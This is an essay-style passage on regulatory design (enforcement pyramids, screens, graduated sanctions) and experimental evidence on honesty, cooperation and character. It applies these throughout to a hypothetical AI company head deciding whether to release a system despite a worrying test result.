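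A group can strengthen this effect by sharing information. The economic historian Avner Greif has described how Maghribi traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean told each other which agents had cheated and then refused to hire them. Mutual monitoring can even answer the regress, which assumes a chain of command with somebody unwatched at the top. If traders who hire a known cheat lose business themselves, everybody has a selfish reason to help punish cheats, and the group doesn't need a final enforcer.

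So Bowles's argument doesn't prove that enforcement must rest on virtue. But a circle of selfish enforcers can fail as easily as it can work. If everyone expects the others to ignore cheating, nobody has a reason to punish it, and this expectation is just as self-confirming as the expectation that they will punish it. A group can also use the same threats to protect a price-fixing agreement or a shared secret. Selfishness alone doesn't determine which of these a group ends up with, and a few people who care about the outcome could change the result.

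Repeated dealing also fails to deter cheating that customers are unlikely to discover. If the customer would find out about only one lapse in five, the expected loss from cheating once falls from 18 to 3.6, and the firm cheats. Repeated dealing doesn't restrain a firm with little future business to lose, either. A developer that expects to go bankrupt unless it releases first may not care what customers will think in three years. The case for character is strongest where outsiders can't see the dangerous act and the harm comes before anyone can respond. The head of the AI company is in that position, with a test result that only three people know about.

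It doesn't follow that the head has the character the position requires. The honesty that keeps labour and credit markets working usually requires each person to give up fairly little, and the markets can survive many cheats. The head may have to give up a fortune, and there may be nobody else to make up for a bad decision. Good character also wouldn't be enough, since a conscientious head can still misread the tests. How many people would make such a sacrifice is an empirical question. So is whether incentives weaken the motive for it, though experiments cited by Bowles suggest that they do.

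Relying on character also requires a way to find or form good people. When a duke asked how to make people obey, Confucius told him to promote the straight above the crooked (Analects 2.19), which requires a duke who can tell them apart. Aristotle needed a wise legislator, but admitted that Sparta was almost the only city whose legislator had paid attention to how citizens were brought up. A critic in Boston Review complains that Bowles also treats citizens as material for a legislator to shape, although Aristotle's citizens took part in ruling. The critic thinks people can acquire public spirit by running things together, as in worker cooperatives. If so, a company might make its engineers more conscientious by giving them a real say in when to release a system. But members of a cooperative mostly bear the results of their own decisions, and a company's engineers could share its interest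 in an early release.

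## The case for institutions that use both

During the Second World War, Chester Bowles (not the economist Samuel Bowles) was an official at the US Office of Price Administration, which had to hold down prices across the American economy. He concluded that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the dishonest 5 percent faced a credible threat of punishment. These figures are his impression and were not measured. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, quote them in support of a third view of institutions, which is mainly about the 75 percent. On this view, most people are willing to do their part but can be corrupted or discouraged, so an institution has to contain the knaves without treating everyone else as a knave.

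The economist Bruno Frey (1997) argues in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* that a constitution must be strict enough to deter people from exploiting each other, but must also convey basic trust in citizens and politicians, because laws that express distrust can destroy their goodwill towards the state. These aims conflict. If outsiders would discover the suppressed test result only one time in a hundred, it takes a penalty of 1,000 to stop a knave at the head of the AI company, and it is difficult to threaten somebody with that penalty while seeming to trust them.

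Frey's solution is to let citizens help make the laws through referendums and popular initiatives. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) add that designing rules around bad people because they do disproportionate harm overlooks how those rules affect civic virtue. If they are right, rules meant to restrain a few knaves may create more of them. A more recent article, *In defense of knavish constitutions*, replies that politics turns people into knaves under any constitution, and that strict limits cultivate virtue better than their absence does. The experimental evidence is also mixed, since Bohnet and Frey found that weak enforcement made people more trustworthy and medium enforcement made them less trustworthy. Referendums are also not much help with a private company, because the people at risk from its decisions have no vote in it.

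### Screening people and options before punishing anyone

In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), the philosopher Philip Pettit approaches the conflict by asking whom a designer of institutions should have in mind. In deviant-centred design, the designer plans for the worst case and makes rewards and penalties large enough to move the most selfish person. In complier-centred design, the designer starts from an ordinary person who is fairly willing to comply.

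Pettit thinks the deviant-centred approach motivates most people far more than necessary, and that the excess does damage. *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design* (Tena-Sánchez, 2011) retells his example of an employee who has to watch the clock because of heavy penalties for lateness. Paying so much attention to the rule makes the employee more aware of ways to shirk without being caught. Severe penalties may also deter conscientious people from taking a job, and very high rewards may attract greedy ones.

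A complier-centred designer considers screens before sanctions. Some screens remove people or options. For example, courts let the parties reject a juror who has an interest in the case, without implying that the juror would have been dishonest. Others add something, such as a channel for complaints or a right to expert advice. The sanctions that follow should be mild and respectfully framed enough not to insult people who would have complied anyway. Severe sanctions come last, for those who repeatedly behave as knaves.

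Screens can do a lot in the running case without accusing the head of anything. The penalty of 20 was too weak to make the head give up a gain of 10. Suppose 4 of the 10 comes from a bonus tied to the release date. If the board cancels the bonus, the gain falls to 6 and the head waits. The board could instead let the two engineers take their doubts to an outside assessor. If that raised the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, the left side of the inequality would rise from 8 to 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14, and the head would wait even with the bonus.

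But cancelling the bonus wouldn't stop a knave, who would compare an expected penalty of 4 with a gain of 6. Screens also need a designer who can see the temptation and has the power to remove it. A board whose members hold shares in the company may not want to remove it.

### How the enforcement pyramid works

For the last step, Pettit builds on Ayres and Braithwaite, who propose an enforcement pyramid. At the bottom, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. Once the company complies, the regulator goes back to being friendly. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there.

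Game theorists call this strategy tit for tat. The political scientist John Scholz recommended it on the assumption that firms care only about costs. Braithwaite, a criminologist, reached the same conclusion after years of watching inspectors and interviewing managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. Many of these managers did costly things for their patients or workers even though they faced almost no legal risk if they didn't. Others cared only about profit, and some managers' motives changed from one month to the next. Ayres and Braithwaite think a policy is probably robust if such different accounts of motivation both support it. But both accounts rest on the assumption that the regulator and the firm will keep meeting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

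One reason to begin with persuasion is that it takes fewer resources than prosecution, which keeps inspectors in court and away from the mines. Another is that people resent being threatened. If your boss gives you $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague, you feel trusted, even though you know you would be in trouble for keeping the money. If the boss adds that you will be fired unless you spend every penny on flowers, you no longer feel trusted, though the boss has the same power in both cases. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to have great power but to mention it rarely.

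But the power to punish has to be real, or at least look real. Suppose a regulator has 100 firms to oversee and a budget of 200. Persuasion costs 1 per firm and a prosecution costs 20, so persuading every firm leaves enough for five prosecutions. That is just enough if only five firms are dishonest and the rest believe the threat. If 75 wavering firms stop believing it, 80 firms hold out and the regulator can prosecute only one in 16 of them, which proves the doubters right. So the regulator can be gentle with most firms only as long as they expect it to be tough with those that hold out.

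A regulator needs mild penalties as well as severe ones. One that can only revoke licences is weak, because politicians won't let it close a television station over a minor breach. Suppose the breach is worth 10 to the station, closure would cost it 1,000, and the station puts the chance of closure at one in 500. The expected penalty is only 2, less than the breach is worth. A fine of 40 that the regulator could impose half the time would carry an expected penalty of 20. Milder steps also make closure easier to defend, because by then the station has ignored advice, a warning and a fine.

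The pyramid doesn't rely on any single motive. Persuasion may be enough for a responsible manager, and fines for a greedy one. An incompetent manager can get expert advice, and the regulator can close a business whose owner would rather go bankrupt than obey. But inspectors have to work out which of these people they are dealing with, and stay friendly without becoming lenient.

The evidence that the pyramid works is weaker than its popularity suggests. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which identified a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over other banks but preferred to speak to them privately. The theory predicts this, but we would also expect it if the industries had captured their regulators, and the study couldn't measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. *Applications of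 Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas* (Ivec and Braithwaite, 2015) lists dozens of agencies that have drawn on the approach, including regulators of nuclear safety, gene technology and aviation, but doesn't assess whether it succeeded.

### Small fines, honours and mixed motives

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fishers, herders and farmers who manage a shared resource themselves. Ostrom (2005) counts graduated sanctions among the features of arrangements that last. The penalty for a first offence is often smaller than the gain from it, and penalties rise for repeated or serious offences. A fine that small can't deter a knave, but the offender learns from it that the neighbours noticed, and the neighbours learn that cheats get caught. This matters to conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good if enough others do. Ostrom's graduated sanctions resemble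 the pyramid, but the users do the monitoring themselves or appoint monitors who answer to them. The users need to be able to see what others take, and they need to survive the first few offences, which they can when the damage is as limited as that done by a farmer who takes too much water one night.

Monitoring and punishing usually burden the people who do them, which is why the chain of selfish inspectors and supervisors broke down in the earlier example. In *The Economy of Esteem*, Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit point out that disapproval is different because people form opinions of each other without deciding to, so nobody has to make them do it. An institution can use this by making conduct visible to people whose good opinion matters.

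Esteem also depends on how a company compares with others. If nearly every AI company published its safety tests, a company would get no praise for doing so but would look bad if it refused. If no company published them, the first to start might win admiration, while the others would lose little. Esteem therefore does more to maintain a good standard than to create one. Its effect also depends on whose esteem a company's head wants. One who mainly wants to impress other founders may get more esteem for a fast release than for a careful one.

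Ancient Athens combined honour, money and punishment in one decree, which Samuel Bowles describes in *Can you pay people to do the right thing?* (World Economic Forum). In 325 BCE the citizens' assembly decided to found a colony and naval station in the Adriatic, and it needed 289 ships to do so. It ordered wealthy Athenians to bring fully equipped ships to the docks by a certain date. The first three to arrive would receive crowns worth 500, 300 and 200 drachmas, at a time when a skilled worker earned about one drachma a day. A herald would announce the crowns at a festival, so that everybody could see the winners' zeal for the people. Anyone who failed to carry out the decree would be fined 10,000 drachmas.

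The decree also gave the public reasons for the expedition, such as safer trade in grain and protection from pirates. A man who thought his burden unfair could challenge another to take it over or exchange estates with him. If the other man refused both, a jury decided which of them was richer and should pay. Bowles describes the crowns as "prizes not bribes", since they covered only a tiny part of a ship's cost and honoured the winners for serving the city.

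The decree is a good example of how to frame a reward, but weak evidence that the framing works. Bowles doesn't report whether the ships arrived on time, and if they did, the fine could explain it. The fine was 20 times the value of the largest crown, which would have worried even a man who cared nothing for honour. A herald could announce the first ship to arrive because anybody at the docks could see it, but he couldn't announce that the head had delayed a release because of a secret test result.

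The British social policy scholar Julian Le Grand looked for rewards that would work on two kinds of public servant, the altruistic "knights" and the selfish "knaves". In the 1990s, some family doctors in Britain controlled budgets for their patients' hospital care. They could keep any savings but had to spend them on their practices. Knights could use the money to improve patients' care and knaves could enjoy better premises, so the government didn't need to know which doctors were which.

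An AI company could copy this by giving any team that finds a serious fault more money for testing. A selfish tester might then exaggerate faults, but false alarms usually do less harm than missed faults. Such a reward is much harder to find for the head of the company, who may gain personally from a release even when waiting would be better for the public. A prize large enough to make up for the fortune lost by waiting would look like a bribe.

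### When the first violation is the disaster

Persuasion is sometimes the wrong place to start. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main criticisms of the pyramid, including that a regulator facing a potentially catastrophic risk may have to use the higher levels immediately. The pyramid also assumes that the regulator can see violations. Baldwin and Black studied the enforcement of British fishing quotas. Boats land their catch all around the coast, and inspectors see only a very small share of it. An official audit found the number of undetected offences "impossible to determine".

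Suppose that every detected violation moves a company up one step and the regulator detects one violation in five. The company gets persuasion the first time, a warning the second and a fine the third, and it loses its licence the sixth. On average, it will commit 15 violations by its first fine and 30 by the time it loses its licence. That may be tolerable if the violations are missing entries in a nursing home's records. But if each one has a one-in-100 chance of causing a disaster, and five companies commit 15 violations each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 53 percent. If the regulator detects only one violation in 100, a company will commit an average of 600 before it loses its licence. If each violation is a dangerous release and the company makes four a year, that would take 150 years.

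Ayres and Braithwaite accept part of this criticism, conceding that persuasion will fail with a profit-maximising firm that the regulator meets only once. They add, though, that governments can punish automatically only for the most serious offences, and a catastrophic release would surely be one of those. Baldwin and Black also mention the counter-argument that persuasion should come first wherever possible, because people who think a regulator is fair are more willing to comply. That is a reason to treat a company with a dangerous system fairly, but not to let it release the system while the regulator is still trying to persuade it.

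The defenders have a better reply on detection. Ayres and Braithwaite report that friendly inspectors get information that tough ones don't. In coal mines and nursing homes, managers would take the inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. In the nursing homes, nearly every inspection produced a useful tip. So a gentle start can make detection more likely. If one of the two engineers talked to an inspector, the chance could rise from one in 100 to near certainty. But this requires an inspector to be there and somebody inside to be willing to talk.

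Regulators can also apply the pyramid in reverse. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and which were willing to comply. This order makes more sense for a dangerous technology, because the regulator knows least at the beginning. Starting strictly needn't insult any company if all of them start under the same strict rules.

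### When the regulator can't or won't escalate

Some regulators never move beyond persuasion. Baldwin and Black mention courts that impose fines too low to deter, and penalties so drastic that nobody believes the regulator will use them, such as revoking the licence of a major utility. Drastic penalties against an AI company could become just as hard to believe if hospitals and banks came to depend on its systems. In *Responsive regulation and developing economies* (2005), Braithwaite adds that severe penalties are expensive and need a capable state. He concedes in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* that a harsher threat at the top doesn't always help, since nonviolent resistance to governments has succeeded about twice as often as armed struggle.

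A regulator may also be unwilling to escalate because it has become too close to the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the conditions that allow cooperation, such as repeated meetings and wide discretion, also allow capture and corruption. Rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion would reduce this risk but also weaken the cooperation that the pyramid depends on.

Their solution, tripartism, brings in a public interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations and be able to prosecute if the regulator didn't. Selfish inspectors would then find it harder to make a private deal. Critics cited by Baldwin and Black doubt that such groups would represent the public, and expect them to cause deadlock or become regulators themselves. Some technologies also involve files that are dangerous in themselves, such as an explanation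 of how a system could help somebody make a weapon, and every extra reader adds to the danger.

The pyramid can also be unfair. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Baldwin and Black discuss, objects that it punishes companies for being uncooperative rather than for the harm they do. A company that causes widespread harm and apologises may get advice, while one that argues over a minor breach gets a fine. That could discourage the wavering 75 percent from complying, since they are supposed to see that serious cheating is punished.

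### Which harms the pyramid suits

The pyramid suits harms that are frequent, visible and individually small, in industries where companies expect to deal with the regulator for years. Poor care in nursing homes usually fits this description, as does most river pollution. It is badly suited to a single violation that is hidden and can't be undone, especially by a company that may not exist next year. Pettit's screens are better for that, since a government can require a company to show its test results and get permission before release.

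The pyramid can then apply to the smaller duties that come before a release. Suppose a company has to report all 50 of its test runs, and inspectors discover one omission in five. A company that habitually leaves out results will get its first fine after about 15 omissions, and could lose its licence before it has anything to sell. But a head who honestly reports 49 runs and leaves out the one that matters would give the regulator no reason to escalate. Stopping that release then depends on one of the two engineers being willing to speak up.

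## How far people act for others, and whether it lasts under pressure

When outside checks fail, safety depends on people who act well against their own interest, such as an engineer who speaks up or a head who would give up 10 to avoid harming strangers. Economists have measured for decades how common such people are, mostly with small sums of money and anonymous strangers. Anonymity removes most of the expected penalty, pF, from the inequality m + pF ≥ g, so any restraint that remains is probably due to m, the person's own concern about the harm.

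### Giving, taking and lying

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 129 papers on an experiment in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with a stranger. Dictators gave away about 28 percent on average. About 36 percent of them gave nothing, and 17 percent gave exactly half. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the data in 2014 and confirmed nearly all of Engel's findings, but they found that dictators gave noticeably less if they could also take money from the stranger. Engel had thought this option made no significant difference.

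List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested how the option to take money affects giving. Students at the University of Maryland received $5 each, and the dictators received another $5 to share. Of the 24 dictators who could only give, 71 percent gave something. The figure fell to 35 percent among dictators who could also take $1 from the stranger, and to 10 percent among those who could take up to $5. List suspects that people feel pushed to give in the usual version because giving nothing is the most selfish choice available, and that leaving the stranger's money alone looks decent once they can take it.

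The results on taking bear more directly on safety, since a leader who releases a dangerous system exposes strangers to a loss. The dictators who could take $5 took about $2.50 on average. In another group, both people had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. There, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took, and the stranger lost only $1 on average. It is encouraging that most of them left a stranger's earnings alone even though they felt no duty to share, but 28 percent still took something.

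The proportion of selfish people depends heavily on the sample. Fehr and Charness compare studies that classify people by their pattern of decisions across a series of choices. These studies classified between 29 and 58 percent of students as selfish, but only 5 to 20 percent of people in broad samples from Denmark, Germany and the United States. A different method of classification put the proportion at 15 to 33 percent in Denmark and Switzerland. Much of the concern people show for others also costs them little. In one experiment, half of the students gave up 25 units of money so that somebody else would gain 350, and the other half did not. Researchers have found generosity with stakes of up to $10,000, but a major AI release can be worth far more than that to the person who decides on it.

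*Preferences for Truth-Telling*, a 2019 paper by the economists Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combines 90 experiments on honesty with more than 44,000 people. Typically, each person rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Nobody can catch an individual liar, but if the average report is well above the expected 3.5, some people must be lying. If each point pays $1, somebody who always reports a six earns an average of $2.50 more than somebody who reports honestly. People gave up about three-quarters of the possible gain from lying, which in this example would mean an average report of just over 4. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made hardly any difference.

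An average like that could come from a quarter of people lying as much as they can, or from everybody exaggerating a little. Both kinds of lying occur in the experiments. If one careless person can turn a technology into a disaster, the people who lie as much as they can matter most, and their number can't be worked out from the average.

In *Civic honesty around the globe*, a field experiment by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. The researchers recorded whether the employee who took each wallet emailed its owner. Silicon Canals reports that 40 percent did so when the wallet held no money and 51 percent when it held a modest sum. In the three countries where the researchers also tried a larger sum, nearly $100, the rate rose further. Neither ordinary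 people nor professional economists had predicted these increases.

An email is an imperfect measure, and a later study in China found that many employees who sent no email had kept the wallet safe for its owner. The employees had also met the person who handed the wallet in, so they may have felt somewhat observed. But the main finding is that adding money raised the gain from keeping the wallet and people kept it less often, which is hard to explain by selfishness. In the inequality, m must have risen faster than g.

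The head of an AI company can't count on the same effect. The finder of a wallet gains what the owner loses, so a larger sum is both more tempting and more obviously wrong to keep. The head's gain comes from willing customers, while the possible harm, which probably won't happen, would fall on people the head will never meet. If the market doubles, g doubles, but the release need not feel any worse.

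### How a few free riders undo cooperation

Returning a wallet doesn't depend on what other finders do, but being careful in a competitive industry may. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, studied this kind of dependence among 44 students in Zurich. The students were in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each person's earnings were

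20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

so a contributor lost 0.6 on every token, although the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone kept their tokens, each would earn 20. If everyone contributed everything, each would earn 32.

The students wrote down how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three in their group. The researchers then applied the plan of one randomly chosen student in each group. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, though usually somewhat less than the others did. About 30 percent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 percent roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others' average rose further.

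Fischbacher and colleagues found this pattern in a study of only 44 people, but it has held up well. *Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and hardly anyone gave a fixed amount regardless of what others did. A replication in Russia found a similar share of conditional cooperators to the original study, but a different mix of other types.

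Some of this apparent cooperation may be confusion. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) criticises a study that reported that at most 4 percent of participants misunderstood the rules. In one of that study's experiments, 74 percent of participants answered another comprehension question wrongly, even after passing a quiz. Participants also gave more when computers "gave" more, although a computer has no use for the money. But Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) found that 38.8 percent of their participants matched others almost exactly. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that blind matching would have made everyone worse off, most of these people stopped matching, so they probably understood the game. The shares are therefore uncertain, but conditional cooperation is unlikely to be just a mistake.

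A single free rider can undo a group's cooperation. Suppose one free rider is grouped with three conditional cooperators, who each contribute 12 tokens in the first round. The free rider earns 34.4 and the others earn 22.4. Each cooperator sees that the rest of the group gave 0, 12 and 12, an average of 8, and gives 8 in the next round. The average they see then falls to 5.3, and after that to 3.6. By the tenth round, they are giving 0.3 tokens each and everyone earns about 20. Four conditional cooperators would have kept giving 12 each in every round.

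Cooperation among people who match each other's contributions lasts only if they match them exactly. If four cooperators each give 90 percent of what the others gave on average in the previous round, their contributions fall from 12 to less than 5 by the tenth round, even though none of them is a free rider. Safety standards in an industry may likewise decline year after year even if most of the companies cared about safety at first, because each company's executives do slightly less than they see the others doing.

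Punishment can stop the decline in cooperation. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let group members pay to reduce each other's earnings. People punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further they fell below the group's standard, even though the punishers gained nothing from it. Cooperation became almost complete and stayed that way.

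Punishing a free rider can take only a small sacrifice. In the example, contributing 12 tokens would cost the free rider 12 − 0.4 × 12 = 7.2 tokens. If each token spent on punishment removes three from its target, the three cooperators can remove those 7.2 tokens by spending 0.8 each. In a group that will never meet again, purely selfish members wouldn't spend even that, so the free rider would go unpunished. But many people are apparently willing to give up a little for the sake of enforcement, and the chain of inspectors and supervisors needed only one such person.

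Replications mostly support the result. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023) repeated an earlier experiment in which people could choose between groups with and without punishment. At five of seven European sites, most participants ended up in the groups with punishment, where people cooperated more and earned more. The results at the other two sites were in the same direction but weaker. But a 2008 comparison of 16 cities by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found that in places where people often punished generous contributors, the option to punish did little for cooperation.

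Peers can also punish only what they see. Fehr and Charness describe a field experiment in 183 rural labour markets in India, where agricultural workers tried to stop wages from falling. Almost none of them would accept a job below the usual wage when other workers could observe the choice, but many more did when nobody could. Similarly, a company's peers can see its published safety policy but not its secret test results.

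### Rivalry, excuses and promises

Rivalry may reduce people's concern for others as well as making that concern harder to act on. A meta-analysis that Fehr and Charness discuss collected 297 estimates of how much weight people put on others' money. When the other person had less than they did, the average weight was 0.39 in dictator experiments and 0.21 in experiments where people had to outguess or bargain with each other. In the running case, where the strangers' expected loss was 36, a weight of 0.39 would make m about 23, and a head with that weight would wait without any penalty. A weight of 0.21 would make m just under 10, and that head would release for a gain of 10.

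This comparison is rough, because weights measured with a few dollars and one stranger may not apply to millions of strangers. In the experiments, the opponent was also the person who stood to lose. The head competes with other companies, so there is less reason to expect rivalry to reduce the head's concern for the people at risk.

The effect is clearer when people can blame bad luck for a selfish choice. In an experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim, which Fehr and Charness also report, dictators divided $20 in front of an audience that would learn only the outcome. When the outcome always depended on the dictator, 57 percent split the money equally. In another version, chance overruled the dictator half the time and gave the stranger nothing. Only 28 percent then chose an equal split, and the other 72 percent chose to give nothing, which the audience couldn't tell from bad luck.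 After an AI accident, outsiders may find it just as hard to tell a fault nobody foresaw from one the head knew about.

The evidence for wilful ignorance has weakened. In an experiment by Dana and colleagues, 74 percent of people splitting money with someone else chose the fair option when they knew what the other person would get, but only 37.5 percent did when they had to click a button to find out. A later meta-analysis of about 6,500 people found a smaller drop, from 57 to 41 percent. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler also found that people avoid the information almost as often when they are dividing money between two other people, with nothing to gain themselves. Laziness, confusion and a dislike of hard choices therefore seem to explain much of the avoidance. Self-deception may still explain some of it. *Corrigendum* (Fehr 2025), a correction to Fehr's review with Charness, calls one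 model of self-deception a convincing explanation of why mildly altruistic people might prefer not to know.

Whatever the motive, ignorance of this kind is easy to prevent. In an experiment by Zachary Grossman, about 45 percent of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the consequences. When they had to choose between knowing and not knowing, 25 percent chose not to know. When the information appeared unless they refused it, only 3 percent refused. An AI company could likewise run the second round of tests automatically unless the head cancelled it in writing.

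Promises seem to help too. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied an exchange in which one person could keep 14 for themselves, or accept 10 and give their partner a good chance of receiving 12. A partner who received nothing couldn't tell whether the cause was selfishness or bad luck. Of those who had promised to share, 79 percent did, compared with 33 percent of those who hadn't promised. Some of the gap may exist because honest people are more willing to make promises, and keeping this promise cost only 4. The result is still evidence that people keep some commitments that nobody can enforce, even when cheating would stay hidden.

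### The dispute over stable character

Most of these experiments observe each person only once or for a few minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether character lasts. In the classic test of that, in the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat in class, exaggerate their athletic results, keep money and lie. Children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The average correlation between two tests was about 0.23, where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. Adults can be changeable too. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* describes members who usually give more help than they get, or usually give less, but often switch between the two from one order to the next.

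Small circumstances can also have large effects. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, the students passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 10 percent of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan. This made no statistically significant difference, but with only 40 people, a real effect could easily go undetected. In a 1978 follow-up, Batson and colleagues found that hurry mattered mainly when people thought the experimenter was counting on them. Many of the seminarians may therefore have been torn between helping the man and keeping their commitment to the experimenter.

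In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake, whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. In one well-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In another, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. If the head of the AI company orders a release, other employees may also find it much easier to refuse once the two engineers have refused.

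Modern researchers can't ethically repeat the whole procedure, but they have repeated its first part. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 70 percent of American participants were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's experiment. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues got 90 percent of their Polish participants to that point in 2017. It is less certain what this behaviour means. Gina Perry and colleagues went back to Milgram's archive and reported in 2020 that participants who believed the man was in pain were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think many participants continued because they believed in the scientific project, rather than because they couldn't disobey. For a company whose staff believe its technology will save the world, that explanation is at least as worrying as blind obedience.

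In 1999 the philosopher Gilbert Harman concluded from such studies that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris took a more moderate position in *Lack of Character* (2002). He accepts that people have stable but narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but denies that many people have broad ones, such as honesty in general. He advises us to trust our own character less and try harder to avoid situations that tempt us. This advice is close to Pettit's case for screens, such as cancelling the release bonus.

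The obedience and hurry experiments are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. Three heads might have concerns about a harm of 4, 8 and 12. If cutting the corner is worth 5, only the first does it; at 10 the first two do, and at 15 all three do. Circumstances greatly change how many of them behave badly, even though each head's concern stays the same. So Milgram's results may show that most people's scruples are weaker than we would hope, but they don't show that people lack stable scruples.

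The effects of situations and personality traits are also closer in size than the stories suggest. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effect of hurry on the seminarians equalled a correlation of about 0.39, and that Milgram's main variations gave similar figures. Situationists had dismissed personality traits because their correlations with behaviour rarely exceeded about 0.3 or 0.4.

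Hartshorne and May's low correlations are the more serious problem, because they suggest that even the order of the three heads would change from one occasion to the next. Research published in 2001 by the psychologist William Fleeson offers a partial answer. Participants reported several times a day how they were behaving. Each person's behaviour varied enormously from hour to hour, but their average over a week or more was very stable. Fleeson concludes that a trait is a tendency that appears over many occasions. But his participants were describing everyday behaviour, and few of them would have faced a serious moral test during the study.

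Some philosophers object that the experiments measure the wrong thing. Gopal Sreenivasan points out that Hartshorne and May decided for themselves what counted as dishonest. A child who pockets loose change may think people can keep what they find, and another who lies may be protecting a friend. Rachana Kamtekar argues that virtue in the ancient sense depends on practical wisdom, or good judgement about all the considerations in a situation. On that view, a helpful person needn't help every time, and the seminarian who hurried on to keep an appointment may have had a reason, if not a good enough one.

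These replies defend the idea of virtue, but they also weaken it as a basis for safety. If virtue requires wisdom, it is probably rare, and an observer can't infer it from a list of good deeds. The child with an unusual idea of property is also hard for others to rely on. A head who sincerely thinks that hiding a preliminary test result isn't dishonest will be consistent by their own standards, but everyone else would consider them dangerous. Safety requires people whose idea of honesty covers the decisions they face.

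Christian Miller, another philosopher, thinks most people have "mixed traits" rather than virtues or vices. These traits are stable but lead to good behaviour in some conditions and bad behaviour in others. The same person may be strongly inclined to help when they feel guilty and to walk away when helping might embarrass them. Many people who cheat also limit it so that they can still think of themselves as honest. This fits well with the experiments on lying and taking, in which many people behaved a little badly but stopped short of the most selfish choice. But some of the research behind this picture has failed to replicate. One well-known study found that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but when 19 laboratories repeated it in 2018, they found no such effect.

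If Miller is right, the most useful question about a candidate for head of an AI company is under what conditions that person behaves badly. It would be a mistake to assume that a candidate who treats colleagues well will show the same concern for strangers.

### Predicting one secret decision

Averages over many occasions can be reliable even when single occasions are not. If any two tests of honesty correlate at r, standard statistics gives the correlation between a person's average on k tests and their average on another k as

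k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With Hartshorne and May's r of 0.23 between tests, the combined score on nine tests has a reliability of 9 × 0.23 / (1 + 8 × 0.23) = 0.73. Nine tests together therefore measure a child's general honesty fairly well, so Fleeson's point applies even to the evidence that situationists rely on.

But the people at risk from an AI release depend on a single decision. The same statistics imply that the average of nine tests correlates with a single new test at only about 0.41. Even an unlimited number of tests would raise this only to the square root of 0.23, or 0.48. Suppose half of all executives would report a dangerous result and half have good records. With a correlation of 0.4, 70 percent of those with good records would report it, compared with 30 percent of those with bad records. That difference is large enough that a company should consider records when choosing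 its head, but the person it chose would still fail to report a dangerous result three times in ten. In a world with twenty developers, each head would have to fail no more than about three times in a thousand.

Personality questionnaires give similar results. The trait that psychologists call Honesty-Humility covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. One of the questions is whether you would steal a million dollars if you could never get caught. In 2018, Daniel Heck and colleagues re-analysed 16 studies with about 5,000 people and found that low scorers were more likely to lie for money. A 2020 meta-analysis by Isabel Thielmann and colleagues put the trait's correlation with generous and cooperative behaviour in experiments at about 0.2. In 2019, Jan Luca Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of around −0.4 with misconduct at work, but much of that research asked people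 to report their own misconduct, and modest people may admit to less or more of it. Candidates for a powerful job can also guess which answer about stealing the million dollars will help them.

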